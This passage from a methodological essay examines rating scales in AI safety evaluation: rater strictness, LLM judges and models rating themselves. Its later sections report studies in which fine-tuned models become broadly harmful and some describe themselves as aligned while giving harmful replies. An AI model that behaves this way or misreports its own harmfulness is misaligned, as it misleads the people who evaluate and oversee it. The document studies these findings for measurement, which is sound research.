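- θₙ, how hateful the comment is.
- δᵢ, how hard it is to get a high rating on the question. A question about genocide should have a higher δ than a question about disrespect.
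- αⱼ, the rater's reluctance to give high ratings.
- τₖ, the extra difficulty of moving from k − 1 to k. The model estimates these steps from the ratings and doesn't require them to be equal.

Suppose θ is 1, δ is 0 and τ is 0.5. For a rater with α = 0, the log-odds are 0.5, so if she is choosing between the two ratings, she gives the higher one 62% of the time. For a rater with α = 1, the log-odds are −0.5, so she gives the higher one 38% of the time.

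The Rasch literature calls α severity, which can be confusing because the meaning of a high α depends on whether high ratings are good or bad. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters* that in the hate speech data, where high ratings are bad, a rater with a high α is less likely to label a comment hateful, so most people would call that rater lenient. On a scale where 5 means safe, a rater with a high α is strict.

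The model can separate raters' strictness from items' scores only if the ratings connect the raters and items to one another. Kennedy and colleagues had 11,143 people rate 50,070 comments. Each person rated 20 ordinary comments, assigned in overlapping batches, and 6 from a reference set shared by all the raters. The researchers could therefore compare two people who had no ordinary comments in common, using the reference set and other raters as links. The estimates of both the comments' scores and the raters' strictness had a reliability of 94%.

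With this approach, Kennedy and colleagues expect a strict rater and a lenient one to give the same comment different ratings, and ask only that each rater be consistent. They also warn that raters can agree and still be inaccurate, because they can share a bias.

Fitting the model can also show that a scale has too many categories. The question about genocide originally had five answers, but the estimated steps between them didn't fit the expected pattern, so the researchers merged the answers into two. Coding the original answers from 1 to 5 and averaging them would have relied on distinctions that the raters weren't making reliably.

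Strictness in this model is relative, because the analyst has to choose the zero, as in the ordered-probit model. *DRIVE-T* (2025), which uses the model to select questions for a chart-reading test, sets the raters' average strictness to 0. If the whole panel is too lenient, the estimates won't show it.

The formula above also gives all raters the same steps τ, so it would correct for Ben's strictness but not for Chloe's spread or Dev's high top threshold. Extended versions allow for some differences in response style and consistency. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that the usual versions still assume that a rater is equally strict with everyone she rates and that the order in which she rates them doesn't affect her strictness, which may be unrealistic. A rater who became used to violent content over a long session would break the second assumption.

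A rater's strictness can also vary by topic. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) fitted a separate Rasch model to the comments about each of eight social groups, which gave every participant eight estimates of how readily they detected hate speech. A single α per participant would have averaged over any differences between the groups.

### How demographic groups use a safety scale

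Mishra and colleagues object to models of this kind for another reason. Placing all raters on one latent scale, they argue, reduces differences in perception to "misfit or residual error". Instead, they measure how well each group's ratings track an outside verdict, without assuming that the groups perceive harm in the same way.

Their first data set consists of AI-generated images and the prompts that produced them. Members of the public rated each image from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), and experts following written guidelines marked it safe or unsafe. The researchers divided the public into 30 groups by ethnicity, age and gender, and used each group's most common rating for each image.

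They calculated two measures. The weighted recall area is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen safe one. The monotonic precision area depends on what proportion of the images at each rating the experts marked unsafe, and is higher if this proportion rises steadily with the rating. If the proportions at ratings 0 to 4 are 10%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 90%, the area is 0.70. If they are 10%, 40%, 40%, 40% and 90%, so that images rated 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely to have been marked unsafe, it falls to 0.53.

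Measured against the experts, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision, but they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the other groups. For East Asian raters as a whole, the proportion of unsafe images did not rise consistently between ratings of 1 and 3. A tester who averaged their ratings would be including differences that had little to do with the experts' verdicts.

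The researchers then replaced the experts' verdicts with the ratings of the rest of the public. The Black groups now had the lowest values on both measures, which was not the case when the experts were the standard. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgement may miss harms that historically marginalised groups perceive and the experts' guidelines cover. This explanation is plausible but untested. The result does show that a group can look unresponsive to harm only because of the standard its ratings are compared with.

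A second data set contains 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity, and the standard was again the ratings of the rest of the crowd. Monotonic precision was lower in groups for whom religion was important and in LGBTQ+ groups. Raters aged 18 to 24 did best on the two measures combined, perhaps because they know the slang used on the sites the comments came from.

The first measure, monotonic precision, does not cleanly separate how a group perceives images from how it uses the scale. Suppose a group gave every safe image a 0 and used 1 to 4 to grade the unsafe ones. It would distinguish safe from unsafe perfectly, but its monotonic precision would be only 0.67, because the experts would have marked every image rated 1 or higher as unsafe. So a low value can result from where a group puts its thresholds. Raters within a group also vary a great deal. On the researchers' index, agreement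 within ethnic groups ranged from 0.23 to 0.27, and agreement with people outside the group ranged from 0.23 to 0.25.

### When a correction removes a warning

Suppose Elif and nine other people rate 20 replies, ten of which mention her religion. She rates those ten 2 points worse than the others do and agrees with them about the rest, so her average is 1 point worse than theirs. A correction that treats this difference as strictness makes all her ratings 1 point better. This halves her concern about the ten replies that mention her religion and makes her look 1 point too lenient about the other ten. If all 20 replies had mentioned her religion, she would have rated every one 2 points worse, as a strict rater would, and the correction would have removed her concern completely.

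If some raters notice a harm that others miss, and that harm appears in much of what they rate, correcting for strictness removes a warranted concern from the scores. The risk is greatest in tests about a single subject, such as bias against one group, because the people who know most about the harm may rate consistently more harshly than everyone else.

A tester can reduce the danger by estimating strictness only from replies unrelated to the disputed harm. In the example, Elif's strictness on those replies is 0, so adjusting for it leaves her 2 points on the other replies unchanged. This assumes that she would be equally strict about both kinds of reply if she perceived them as the other raters do, which the tester can't confirm from the ratings.

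The ratings also can't show that her concern is warranted. She might recognise a coded insult that the others don't know, or she might have misread the joke. Mishra and colleagues recommend examining the items on which a group differs and supplementing the numbers with qualitative research. They also say that their measures are not meant for excluding groups that respond less to a chosen standard. Statistical screening needs the same care. Kennedy and colleagues removed raters whose labels seemed poor, partly based on how well their ratings fitted the model. This can catch people who click at random, but someone who notices what nobody else does will also give ratings that fit the model poorly.

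Leaving the ratings uncorrected doesn't protect a minority either. If nine people give the joke a 1 and Elif gives it a 4, the average is 1.3, which looks harmless. Publishing the ratings separately for each group would show the disagreement, but if a group has only a few raters, readers could easily mistake one person's rating habits for the group's opinion.

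## Language models as raters

A human rater reports one category and leaves no record of how close she came to choosing another, but an LLM judge can provide that information. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and before writing each one it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The tester gives the judge a reply, scoring instructions and a scale. When the judge is about to write its score, the probabilities of "1", "2", "3" and so on form its score distribution.

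### Three scores from one distribution

Here are an invented judge's distributions for two replies, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful):

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most probable score | Mean, labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Mean, labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 70% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 15% | 1 | 1.90 | 2.65 |
| Second | 50% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 1 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

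A *sampled score* is a random draw from the distribution, so the first reply would usually get a 1 but would get a 5 in about one run in seven. The *most probable score* is the same in every run, but here it is 1 for both replies, so it doesn't show the difference between them. The *mean score* is the sum of the category numbers, each multiplied by its probability.

The mean uses the whole distribution, but it treats the ratings as cardinal by adding category numbers as if they were amounts of harm. Changing the top label from 5 to 10 reverses the order of the two replies. A score of 1.90 depends on equal steps between categories just as much as a score of 2 does, although it looks more precise. The mean also averages over the judge's uncertainty about one reply, not over replies that differ in harm.

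*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested how often each kind of score picks the reply that people preferred. Four judges rated two collections of paired replies by scoring replies singly, scoring them in pairs or choosing between them. The mean was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored replies singly without explaining its reasoning, using the mean raised accuracy on one collection from 84% to 88%, but only from 88.5% to 89.7% on that collection's safety questions. Much of the overall gain came from the 17% of pairs in which the most probable scores were tied. The mean picked the preferred reply in 72% of those pairs.

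The same experiment suggests that a tester can use the whole distribution without assuming equal steps. One method is to draw a score for each reply and compare how often each reply's score is higher. In the table, the second reply's score is higher in 38% of draws and the first reply's in about 25%, and relabelling the scores doesn't change these figures as long as their order stays the same. With GPT-4o, this method was 87.8% accurate, almost the same as using the mean. But it ignores how much worse a 5 is than a 4, so it would be a poor way to detect the first reply's small chance of being catastrophic.

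Asking the judge to reason before it scores makes the distribution narrower, because the probabilities then depend on the one line of argument it wrote and no longer reflect others it might have written. In the same experiment, GPT-4o's average standard deviation fell from about 10% of the scale to 4% with reasoning. The mean did better without reasoning in 30 of the 40 cases in which judges gave scores. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, instead had several judges reason and score each reply 50 times, then used the frequencies of the scores as the distribution. This keeps the benefit of reasoning and recovers the spread, but it takes 50 times as much computation as a single run.

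### Nine models and one set of hate speech questions

Sachdeva and Boudol give the most detailed account of how language models use a rating scale. They asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, the ten questions about social media comments that Kennedy and colleagues had asked people. The models rated 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human ratings, and a larger set of 5,990 comments. Sachdeva and Boudol then fitted the many-facet Rasch model, which separates how hateful a comment is from how readily each rater gives high ratings.

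All nine models attributed hateful features to comments more readily than the median person did. The estimates of α, a rater's reluctance to give high ratings, were −0.18 for GPT-5.4 and −0.76 for GPT-OSS 120B. For the same comment and question, GPT-OSS's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were therefore about 1.8 times those of GPT-5.4. Averaging the nine models' ratings would reduce the effect of differences between them, but the panel would still rate comments as more hateful than the median person would.

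A single figure for each model's strictness also misses variation between questions and between the groups that comments were about. The models were more willing to call a comment hate speech than their overall strictness implied, but less willing to say that it dehumanised people, called for violence or called for genocide. About 88% of both people and models rated one comment about disabled people as a call for violence, but 75% of people and only 11% of models rated it as a call for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the severe questions more literally. Every model was more likely to find hate in comments about Muslims than its overall strictness implied, while most were less likely to find it in comments about gay people. Reversing the order of the questions made the four least capable of the nine models significantly less likely to give high ratings.

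The language models also had trouble with the answer categories. Most questions had five answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In the Rasch model, each step τ is the point where a rater is equally likely to choose a category or the one below it. These points should rise from one category to the next. If they don't, at least one category is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment.

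A question with three answers shows why. If the two steps are at −1 and 1, a rater looking at a comment halfway between them gives the middle answer 58% of the time. If the steps are reversed, at 1 and −1, she gives the middle answer only 16% of the time and each of the end answers 42% of the time. She is then treating it almost as a yes-or-no question, but a tester who codes the answers as 1, 2 and 3 counts her jump from one end to the other as two steps.

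For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models' steps were in no consistent order. The models still agreed well with one another on two of these questions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.758 among models and 0.697 among people for violence, and 0.723 among models and 0.553 among people for dehumanisation. For genocide, it was lower among models (0.547) than among people (0.640). High agreement can't show that a scale works, because models that all jump from "disagree" to "agree" will agree very well. People had similar trouble with these questions, which is why Kennedy and colleagues had merged the answers into two categories.

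Despite all this, the models ranked the comments in nearly the same order as people did. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated a hatefulness score for each comment from the models' ratings alone and another from people's ratings. The rank correlation between the two was 0.916, where 1 would mean an identical order. They had first merged the models' answers in the same way as the people's, so the correlation applies to carefully constructed scores rather than raw averages of the original answers.

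The questions fell in a similar order on both scales, but those on dehumanisation, violence and genocide lay much further apart on the scale built from the models' ratings than on the human scale. Stretching part of a scale can reverse the order of two averages, just as relabelling can, even if every reply keeps its rank. A rank correlation between raters is therefore good evidence for using a judge to find the worst replies, but much weaker evidence for averaging its scores.

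### Crowding near the top and pulling to the middle

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges score replies to 5,000 prompts. Each judge scored each reply ten times, with some randomness in the sampling. The most consistent judges gave their own most frequent score in 70% to 80% of runs, and the least consistent did so in 40% to 50%.

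The scores also crowded near the top of the scale. Each prompt had one reply that GPT-4 preferred and one that it rejected, and some judges gave even the rejected replies an average score between 7 and 8 out of 10. With five categories, Llama 70B scored the preferred reply higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it gave both replies the same score in about 42% of pairs. With ten categories, it tied in about 27%. Girrbach and colleagues describe the judges as generous, arguing that most replies look good when judged alone. The ties show that the scores are compressed, but it is harder to show that they are inflated without people's scores for the same replies, because many of the replies may have deserved a 7.

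Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, compared models' scores with clinicians' scores and found that the models' were pulled towards the middle of the scale. They used a test for cognitive impairment in which patients draw a clock and clinicians score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The sample had about 100 drawings for each score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that clinicians had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 they had scored 5. Models from Google and Anthropic showed the same pull more strongly. Because most errors were of one point, 92% of GPT-5's scores were within a point of the clinicians', a figure that overstates its accuracy at the ends of the scale.

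Some errors towards the middle are unavoidable, since a rater who misjudges a drawing that deserves a 0 can only score it too high. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5 with an image model trained on scored drawings than with a perfect rater. About 26% of the image model's scores erred towards the middle, against 34% of GPT-5's, which is a moderate excess. Adding thirty scored examples to the instructions raised the share of 5s that GPT-5 got right from 22% to 52%, but the share of 0s only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical vocabulary made the scores worse, which is evidence against the idea that GPT-5 avoids extreme scores out of caution about medical matters.

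Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences teaches models people's reluctance to use extreme ratings, though the experiment doesn't test this. They also argue that GPT-5 could recognise extreme drawings, because it gave some 5s. I doubt that it could at the top of the scale, because it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 of those that deserved a 5. A judge with too high a threshold for a 5 would still give more 5s to the better drawings, so GPT-5 seems to have had trouble telling the two kinds apart.

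The same compression of the scale can produce both sets of findings, depending on which replies the judge rates. Suppose a judge's average score on a scale from 1 to 10 is 4 plus half the score a reply deserves. A reply that deserves a 2 gets a 5, one that deserves an 8 gets an 8, and one that deserves a 10 gets a 9. In a sample that covers the whole scale, scores seem pulled inward from both ends. In a sample of chatbot replies that deserve between 4 and 8, every score lies between 6 and 8, which looks like inflation. The studies also differed in their instructions, models and subject matter. Separating these causes would require giving the same judges a balanced sample of chatbot replies that people had already scored.

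On a harm scale, most replies deserve the lowest score, so even a slight tendency to avoid it can distort the average. If 990 of 1,000 transcripts deserve a 1 and the other 10 deserve a 10, the correct average is 1.09. If the judge instead gives a 2 to a tenth of the harmless transcripts and an 8 to the 10 harmful ones, the average is about 1.17. More than half of the excess over 1 then comes from harmless transcripts, so a model could lower its score more by sounding blander than by eliminating the harmful replies.

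### The number of categories

Whether a finer scale reduces ties can depend on how the score is taken from the model. Wang and colleagues found that going from 9 categories to 99 cut ties between GPT-4o's median scores from 17% of pairs to 9%. But ties between its most probable scores rose from 17% to 20%, presumably because it kept returning the same few numbers.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on all three scales. Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters give nearly the same score to the same item and clearly different scores to different items. Over all items, the average human score and the average model score agreed best on the scale from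 0 to 5 (0.853), followed by 0 to 100 (0.840) and 0 to 10 (0.805).

The type of material mattered far more than the scale. These are the figures for the scale from 0 to 5:

| Material | Reliability of the people | Reliability of the models | Agreement between people and models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of sentences (STS-B) | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.905 |
| Toxicity of statements (ToxiGen) | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.862 |
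| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.891 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.565 |
| Open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.517 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.930 | 0.573 | 0.582 |
| All items | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |

Li and colleagues call the high figure for all items a "reliability illusion" because it hides how poorly the models agreed on open-ended answers and summaries. The results for toxicity and moral choices are somewhat reassuring for a safety team, but an audit of long conversations is probably more like MT-Bench. Part of the gap between people and models comes from panel size, since an average over 12 raters is more reliable than one over 6 equally good raters.

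Agreement was highest on the scale from 0 to 10 for open-ended answers and on the scale from 0 to 100 for sentence similarity, so the advantage of the scale from 0 to 5 is not a general rule. With 25 items per benchmark, such differences could easily be due to chance. Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so the experiment compared ranges rather than numbers of categories. The intraclass correlation also treats the scores as interval data. The clearest practical lesson is that testers shouldn't convert scores from one scale to another by dividing. After the researchers rescaled each judge's scores to a common range, agreement between the judge's scores from the three scales was about 0.95 for toxicity and moral choices, but only 0.74 on average for open-ended answers.

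### Yes-or-no rubrics

Another option is to replace the scale with a list of criteria and have the judge decide whether a reply meets each one. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, found that judges matched people's verdicts about 20 percentage points better with two categories than with three on macro F1, which gives each category equal weight. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to separate good reports from bad ones. The figure doesn't quite show this, because raters who guess also agree more often with two options than with three.

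With yes-or-no criteria, no one has to assume equal steps within each criterion, but a judge may still set the threshold for a yes higher or lower than people do. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance questions, compares a judge's verdicts with those of two people in 200 cases. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.69 and 0.64 between the judge and each person, and 0.82 between the two people. The judge's most common error was to accept an answer that the people rejected. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a study of AI-written research plans, three judges were stricter than the experts. They agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' verdicts that a plan failed a criterion, but with only 22% to 49% of their verdicts that it met one. A safety team that reports the percentage of criteria met could therefore get a much higher or lower figure than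 people would give, and might not notice.

### Judges in safety audits

There is less evidence on how well language models rate safety than on how well they rate general quality. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), a study of safety training, compared GPT-4o with human raters on 152 samples. They agreed on 98.2% of the safe labels, but GPT-4o was significantly more likely to call a reply unsafe. Erring on the side of caution seems sensible, but it can change how systems rank. A strict threshold lowers the score of a system with many borderline replies more than that of a system whose replies are either clearly safe or clearly dangerous.

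Researchers often check a judge by comparing its scores with those of a second judge. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a study of whether narrow training makes models broadly misaligned, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score 240 completions per model from 0 to 10. As a check, GPT-4.1-mini scored 100 completions, with roughly equal numbers from the low, middle and high parts of the scale. Such a sample helps find errors at the extremes, but agreement tends to look better when the items differ widely. The check may therefore overstate how well two judges agree on a typical model whose completions nearly all deserve similar scores. Two judges can also share a bias, as the nine models did with hate speech.

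*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more cautious way to look for signs that a developer has built its own interests into a model, such as evasive answers on certain subjects. A judge rates features of each answer on scales with 2, 4, 7 and 10 points, and the auditors treat the ratings as ordinal. They draw a conclusion only if the model's ratings differ significantly from those of other models under identical conditions. This avoids interpreting absolute scores, although a judge that is stricter about one model's style could still produce a difference.

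### Mapping a judge's scores to human ratings

If a judge's thresholds differ from people's, a tester can collect human ratings for some of the replies and estimate the difference. Maia Polo and colleagues do this with an ordered-logit model, a relative of the ordered-probit model described earlier. They first convert the judge's score distribution for each reply into a position Z on a latent scale. They then use the human ratings to estimate people's thresholds α. In the simplest version, after rescaling Z, the probability that a person gives a rating of k or higher is

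P(human rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Z − αₖ)).

For instance, if a reply is at 1.5 and people's thresholds for ratings of 3, 4 and 5 are at 0, 1 and 3, the reply has an estimated 82% chance of getting at least a 3, a 62% chance of at least a 4 and an 18% chance of a 5. Averaging these probabilities over all of a system's replies gives estimated exceedance shares on the human scale. The tester can then check for dominance or apply stated losses without averaging the judge's category numbers.

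Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method with six judges and between 20 and 320 human labels. On ratings of general quality and preferences between replies, it predicted people's judgements better than the judges' raw probabilities did. It also matched or beat a simpler statistical correction.

The simplest version moves the thresholds but keeps the judge's order of replies, so it can't help when a judge ranks replies wrongly, as GPT-5 may have done with the best clock drawings. A fuller version adds features of the reply that affect judges and people differently, such as length. All six judges gave longer replies lower scores than people did. Katoch and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4 favoured longer replies when it compared pairs. These findings can both be true if people like long replies even more than judges do, in which case removing a judge's whole preference for length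 would move its scores further from people's ratings.

The correction also assumes that judges and people respond to the same underlying quantity, except for differences explained by the features in the model. The hate speech results suggest that a safety team would need to include at least the group or topic concerned among those features. Rare harms are also difficult to handle because, if one reply in 200 is catastrophic, a random sample of 320 will contain only one or two, far too few to locate the top threshold. The team could have people rate more of the replies that the judge scored as harmful, but it would have to account for this selection in the analysis and also check some of the replies that the judge passed.

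### A new judge in the middle of a trend

A team that tracks a safety score over time will eventually have to replace its judge, because developers replace their models every few months. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) covers five such changes in essay scoring. Strictness changed every time, but not in a consistent direction, even within one developer's series of models. Agreement with the reference scores rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4 and fell when Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) also found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that newer judges are not reliably better. They tested successive upgrades in two families of models, and only the step from the smallest Qwen3 judge to the next size brought a robust gain.

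Changing the judge model can cause worse problems than a shift in strictness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a system in which a judge selects the best 30% of a set of proposals. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, 59% of the selection changed, compared with about 70% if the proposals had been chosen at random. The new judge had given 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores gave little basis for selection.

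Changing the scoring instructions can have a similar effect. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitated an unannounced change of policy by keeping the same judge but telling it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower of two neighbouring scores when in doubt. Anyone who saw only the averages could have concluded that the system had become worse.

As with human raters whose standards change, the remedy is to have the new judge score some old transcripts too. Using one judge for all the models in a comparison, as Anthropic did in its audit of Mythos 5.1, avoids the problem within a publication but not between publications. The team should also compare the full distributions of the two judges' scores. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, subtracting the difference between the averages will not restore the lost distinctions between transcripts.

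## Language models rating themselves

When a tester asks a model to rate its own harmfulness from 0 to 10, it is much less clear what the number describes than when an LLM judge scores a particular transcript. A 3 could refer to the model's typical reply to an ordinary user or to its worst reply to someone trying to provoke it. The rating could be relative to other chatbots, to people or to an earlier version of the model. It also depends on the model's threshold for each number on the scale.

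A change in the rating is just as ambiguous. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 10% of a fixed set of prompts and rates itself 3. After more training, it rates itself 6. There are at least three possible explanations:

- Its behaviour changed, and it now gives harmful replies to 30% of the prompts.
- Its thresholds changed. It still gives harmful replies to 10% of the prompts, but that now gets a 6.
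- Only its way of answering changed. The training made it choose higher numbers in general, or describe itself as a villain whenever someone asks what it is like.

Repeating the question won't distinguish between these. The tester has to measure the behaviour separately, and can check for a shift in thresholds by having the model rate the same reference replies before and after training.

### Models trained into and out of misalignment

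Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, measured both how models behaved and how they rated themselves. They fine-tuned (further trained) three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers then realigned the models by training them on correct answers or secure code. Including the three originals, this made 15 models.

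To measure harmfulness, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts and collected ten replies to each. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only the worst of the ten counted. For the self-assessments, they used four formats:

- The model chose between two words, such as "harmless" and "harmful".
- It placed itself on a scale from 0 to 10.
- It rated from 1 to 5 how well a statement about itself fitted.
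- It read a rule such as that harmless agents answer in French and harmful agents in German, and then answered an unrelated question.

For each of six pairs of traits, including good and evil, and honest and dishonest, the researchers rescaled the four results to run from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned) and averaged them. The average over all six pairs was 0.04 for the original models, 0.53 for the misaligned ones and 0.19 for the realigned ones.

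The average depends on the mix of answer formats. The misaligned trivia models looked very harmful when they chose between two words and least harmful when they gave a number. Suppose one model chooses "harmful" 90% of the time but rates itself 3 out of 10, and another chooses it 60% of the time and rates itself 5. With equal weights, their averages are 0.60 and 0.55. If the number counts twice as much as the choice, the averages are 0.50 and 0.53, which reverses the order.

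A score near 0.5 is also hard to interpret. The researchers sensibly varied the order of the words, the meaning of each language and the direction of the statements, so a model that ignored the content of the questions would score about 0.5 in three of the four formats. The models trained on insecure code often produced random text or programming instructions, so their average of 0.38 may partly reflect confusion. The misaligned trivia models averaged 0.67, which is too high for confusion to explain.

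### An order and a gap

These are the averages over the three model sizes, with self-ratings for the harmless–harmful pair only:

| Models | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Misaligned, trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Misaligned, code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Realigned, trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Realigned, code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across the 15 individual models, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.79. This figure depends only on the order of the models on each measure, so it doesn't require assuming equal steps between ratings.

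However, the scores used to rank the models are themselves averages of ordinal ratings, and assigning different numbers to the rating categories can change the ranking. Two of the models had average scores of 3.38 and 3.39 from the judge, so even slightly different numbers could reverse their order.

The correlation also depends heavily on the extremes. The three original models had the lowest measured harmfulness and the three misaligned trivia models had the highest. For the other nine, the rank correlation calculated from the published averages is only about 0.2. Removing both ends of a range usually lowers a correlation, and nine models is a small sample. But a safety team would mostly want help with the models in the middle, since the most and least harmful ones are easy to recognise from their replies.

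The realigned trivia models scored 0.43 on measured harmfulness and rated themselves 0.14. The difference of 0.29 is the amount by which they understated their harmfulness only if the steps within each measure are equal and the same value represents the same amount of harm on both. On the judge's scale, a model whose worst replies all got a 3 scores 0.5. If the tester placed category 3 a fifth of the way from harmless to severely harmful, the same replies would score 0.2.

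The two measures also describe different things. If a model has a 10% chance of giving a harmful reply on each attempt, it will give at least one harmful reply in ten attempts on about 65% of prompts (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). A self-rating of 0.14 might therefore fairly describe the model's typical reply, even if its worst replies score 0.43.

Comparing two models on the same measures avoids the subtraction. The smallest realigned trivia model and the middle-sized misaligned trivia model both scored 0.60 on measured harmfulness, but the first rated itself 0.17 and the second 0.59. Realignment had lowered the smallest model's measured harmfulness only from 0.73 to 0.60, while its self-rating fell from 0.63 to 0.17. Perhaps the training restored the model's usual way of describing itself and left much of the harmful behaviour in place. But counting only the worst of ten replies can also hide an improvement.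 If a model went from replying harmfully on every attempt to doing so on one in five, 89% of prompts would still produce at least one harmful reply in ten. Scoring all ten replies would help to show which explanation is right.

### Harmful models that identify as safe

In a follow-up, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned another model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on six kinds of harmful data. They gave each version the same self-assessment and also asked which of two descriptions of AI systems it resembled more. The versions trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous sports advice chose the description of the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials.

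The versions trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned system. Yet when the researchers judged each prompt by the worst of ten replies, these versions gave harmful replies to 65%, 97% and 92% of prompts, respectively. Their self-assessments had also risen, from 0.04 for the original model to between 0.28 and 0.41. A choice between two descriptions changes only when a model crosses a single threshold, so it can't show a change too small to reach that threshold. Comparing each version with the original would have revealed the rise, but a safety team that used 0.5 as its pass mark would have passed all three.

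The same experiment gives a reason to check thresholds even when self-ratings and behaviour agree. Each fine-tuned model also rated the others' replies, using the judge's scoring instructions. All six overrated the harm in harmless replies and underrated it in harmful ones. The model trained on risky financial advice, whose self-reports matched its behaviour most closely, scored replies about two points too high when the judge had given them a 1. Its high self-rating may partly reflect a tendency to rate anything as harmful. Weckauff and colleagues did not have the original model rate these replies, so we can't tell whether the fine-tuning caused this.

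### Wording and the direction of the scale

A model may also favour high or low numbers whatever the question is. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate this habit from the trait by using statements that point in opposite directions. In their formula, the answer is

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait and b is the habit of choosing high or low numbers. The sign k is +1 if agreement indicates more of the trait and −1 if it indicates less, and ε is random error.

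Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to "I give dangerous advice" and 4 to "I refuse to give dangerous advice". Half the difference between the answers is 0, so the estimate of θ is the midpoint, 3. The average of the answers is one point above the midpoint, so the estimate of b is 1. For a model that answers 4 and 2, the estimates are 4 for θ and 0 for b. Both models would score 4 on a questionnaire with only the first statement.

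Meyer and colleagues applied the formula to a personality questionnaire that 56 models and 20,993 people had answered. For neuroticism, the correlation between average answers to the two kinds of statement was −0.82 among people, as expected if they were responding to the content, and +0.68 among models. Under the formula's assumptions, the share of the variation due to b is (1 + correlation)/2, which is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across five traits, the models' share ranged from 81% to 90%. Five of the models gave every statement the same number.

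Summed scales help less with self-ratings when a model prefers high numbers, because that preference doesn't cancel in the total if all the statements point the same way. On 29 questionnaires and tasks, the models' answers looked highly consistent when nearly all the items pointed the same way, but the consistency fell to about zero when the items were balanced between the two directions. Commercial models showed this preference less than open ones, but more than people. The formula still assumes equal steps between ratings, because it does arithmetic on them.

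Another precaution is to reverse the order of the answers. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) uses two versions of each question, one with the answers listed from high to low and one from low to high. Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the order for every question did not remove the problem. They suggest reversing it for half the questions, but haven't tested this.

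In the self-assessment of the GPT-4.1 models, agreement was a good sign for some statements and a bad sign for others. But in all the published questions that used a 0 to 10 scale, 10 was the bad end, so a model that favoured low numbers would look harmless on them.

### Self-ratings compared with behaviour

Questionnaires written for people, with questions about parties and worries, may suit language models badly. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 questions about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. He put each question to 25 models 30 times, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' replies for the same five traits.

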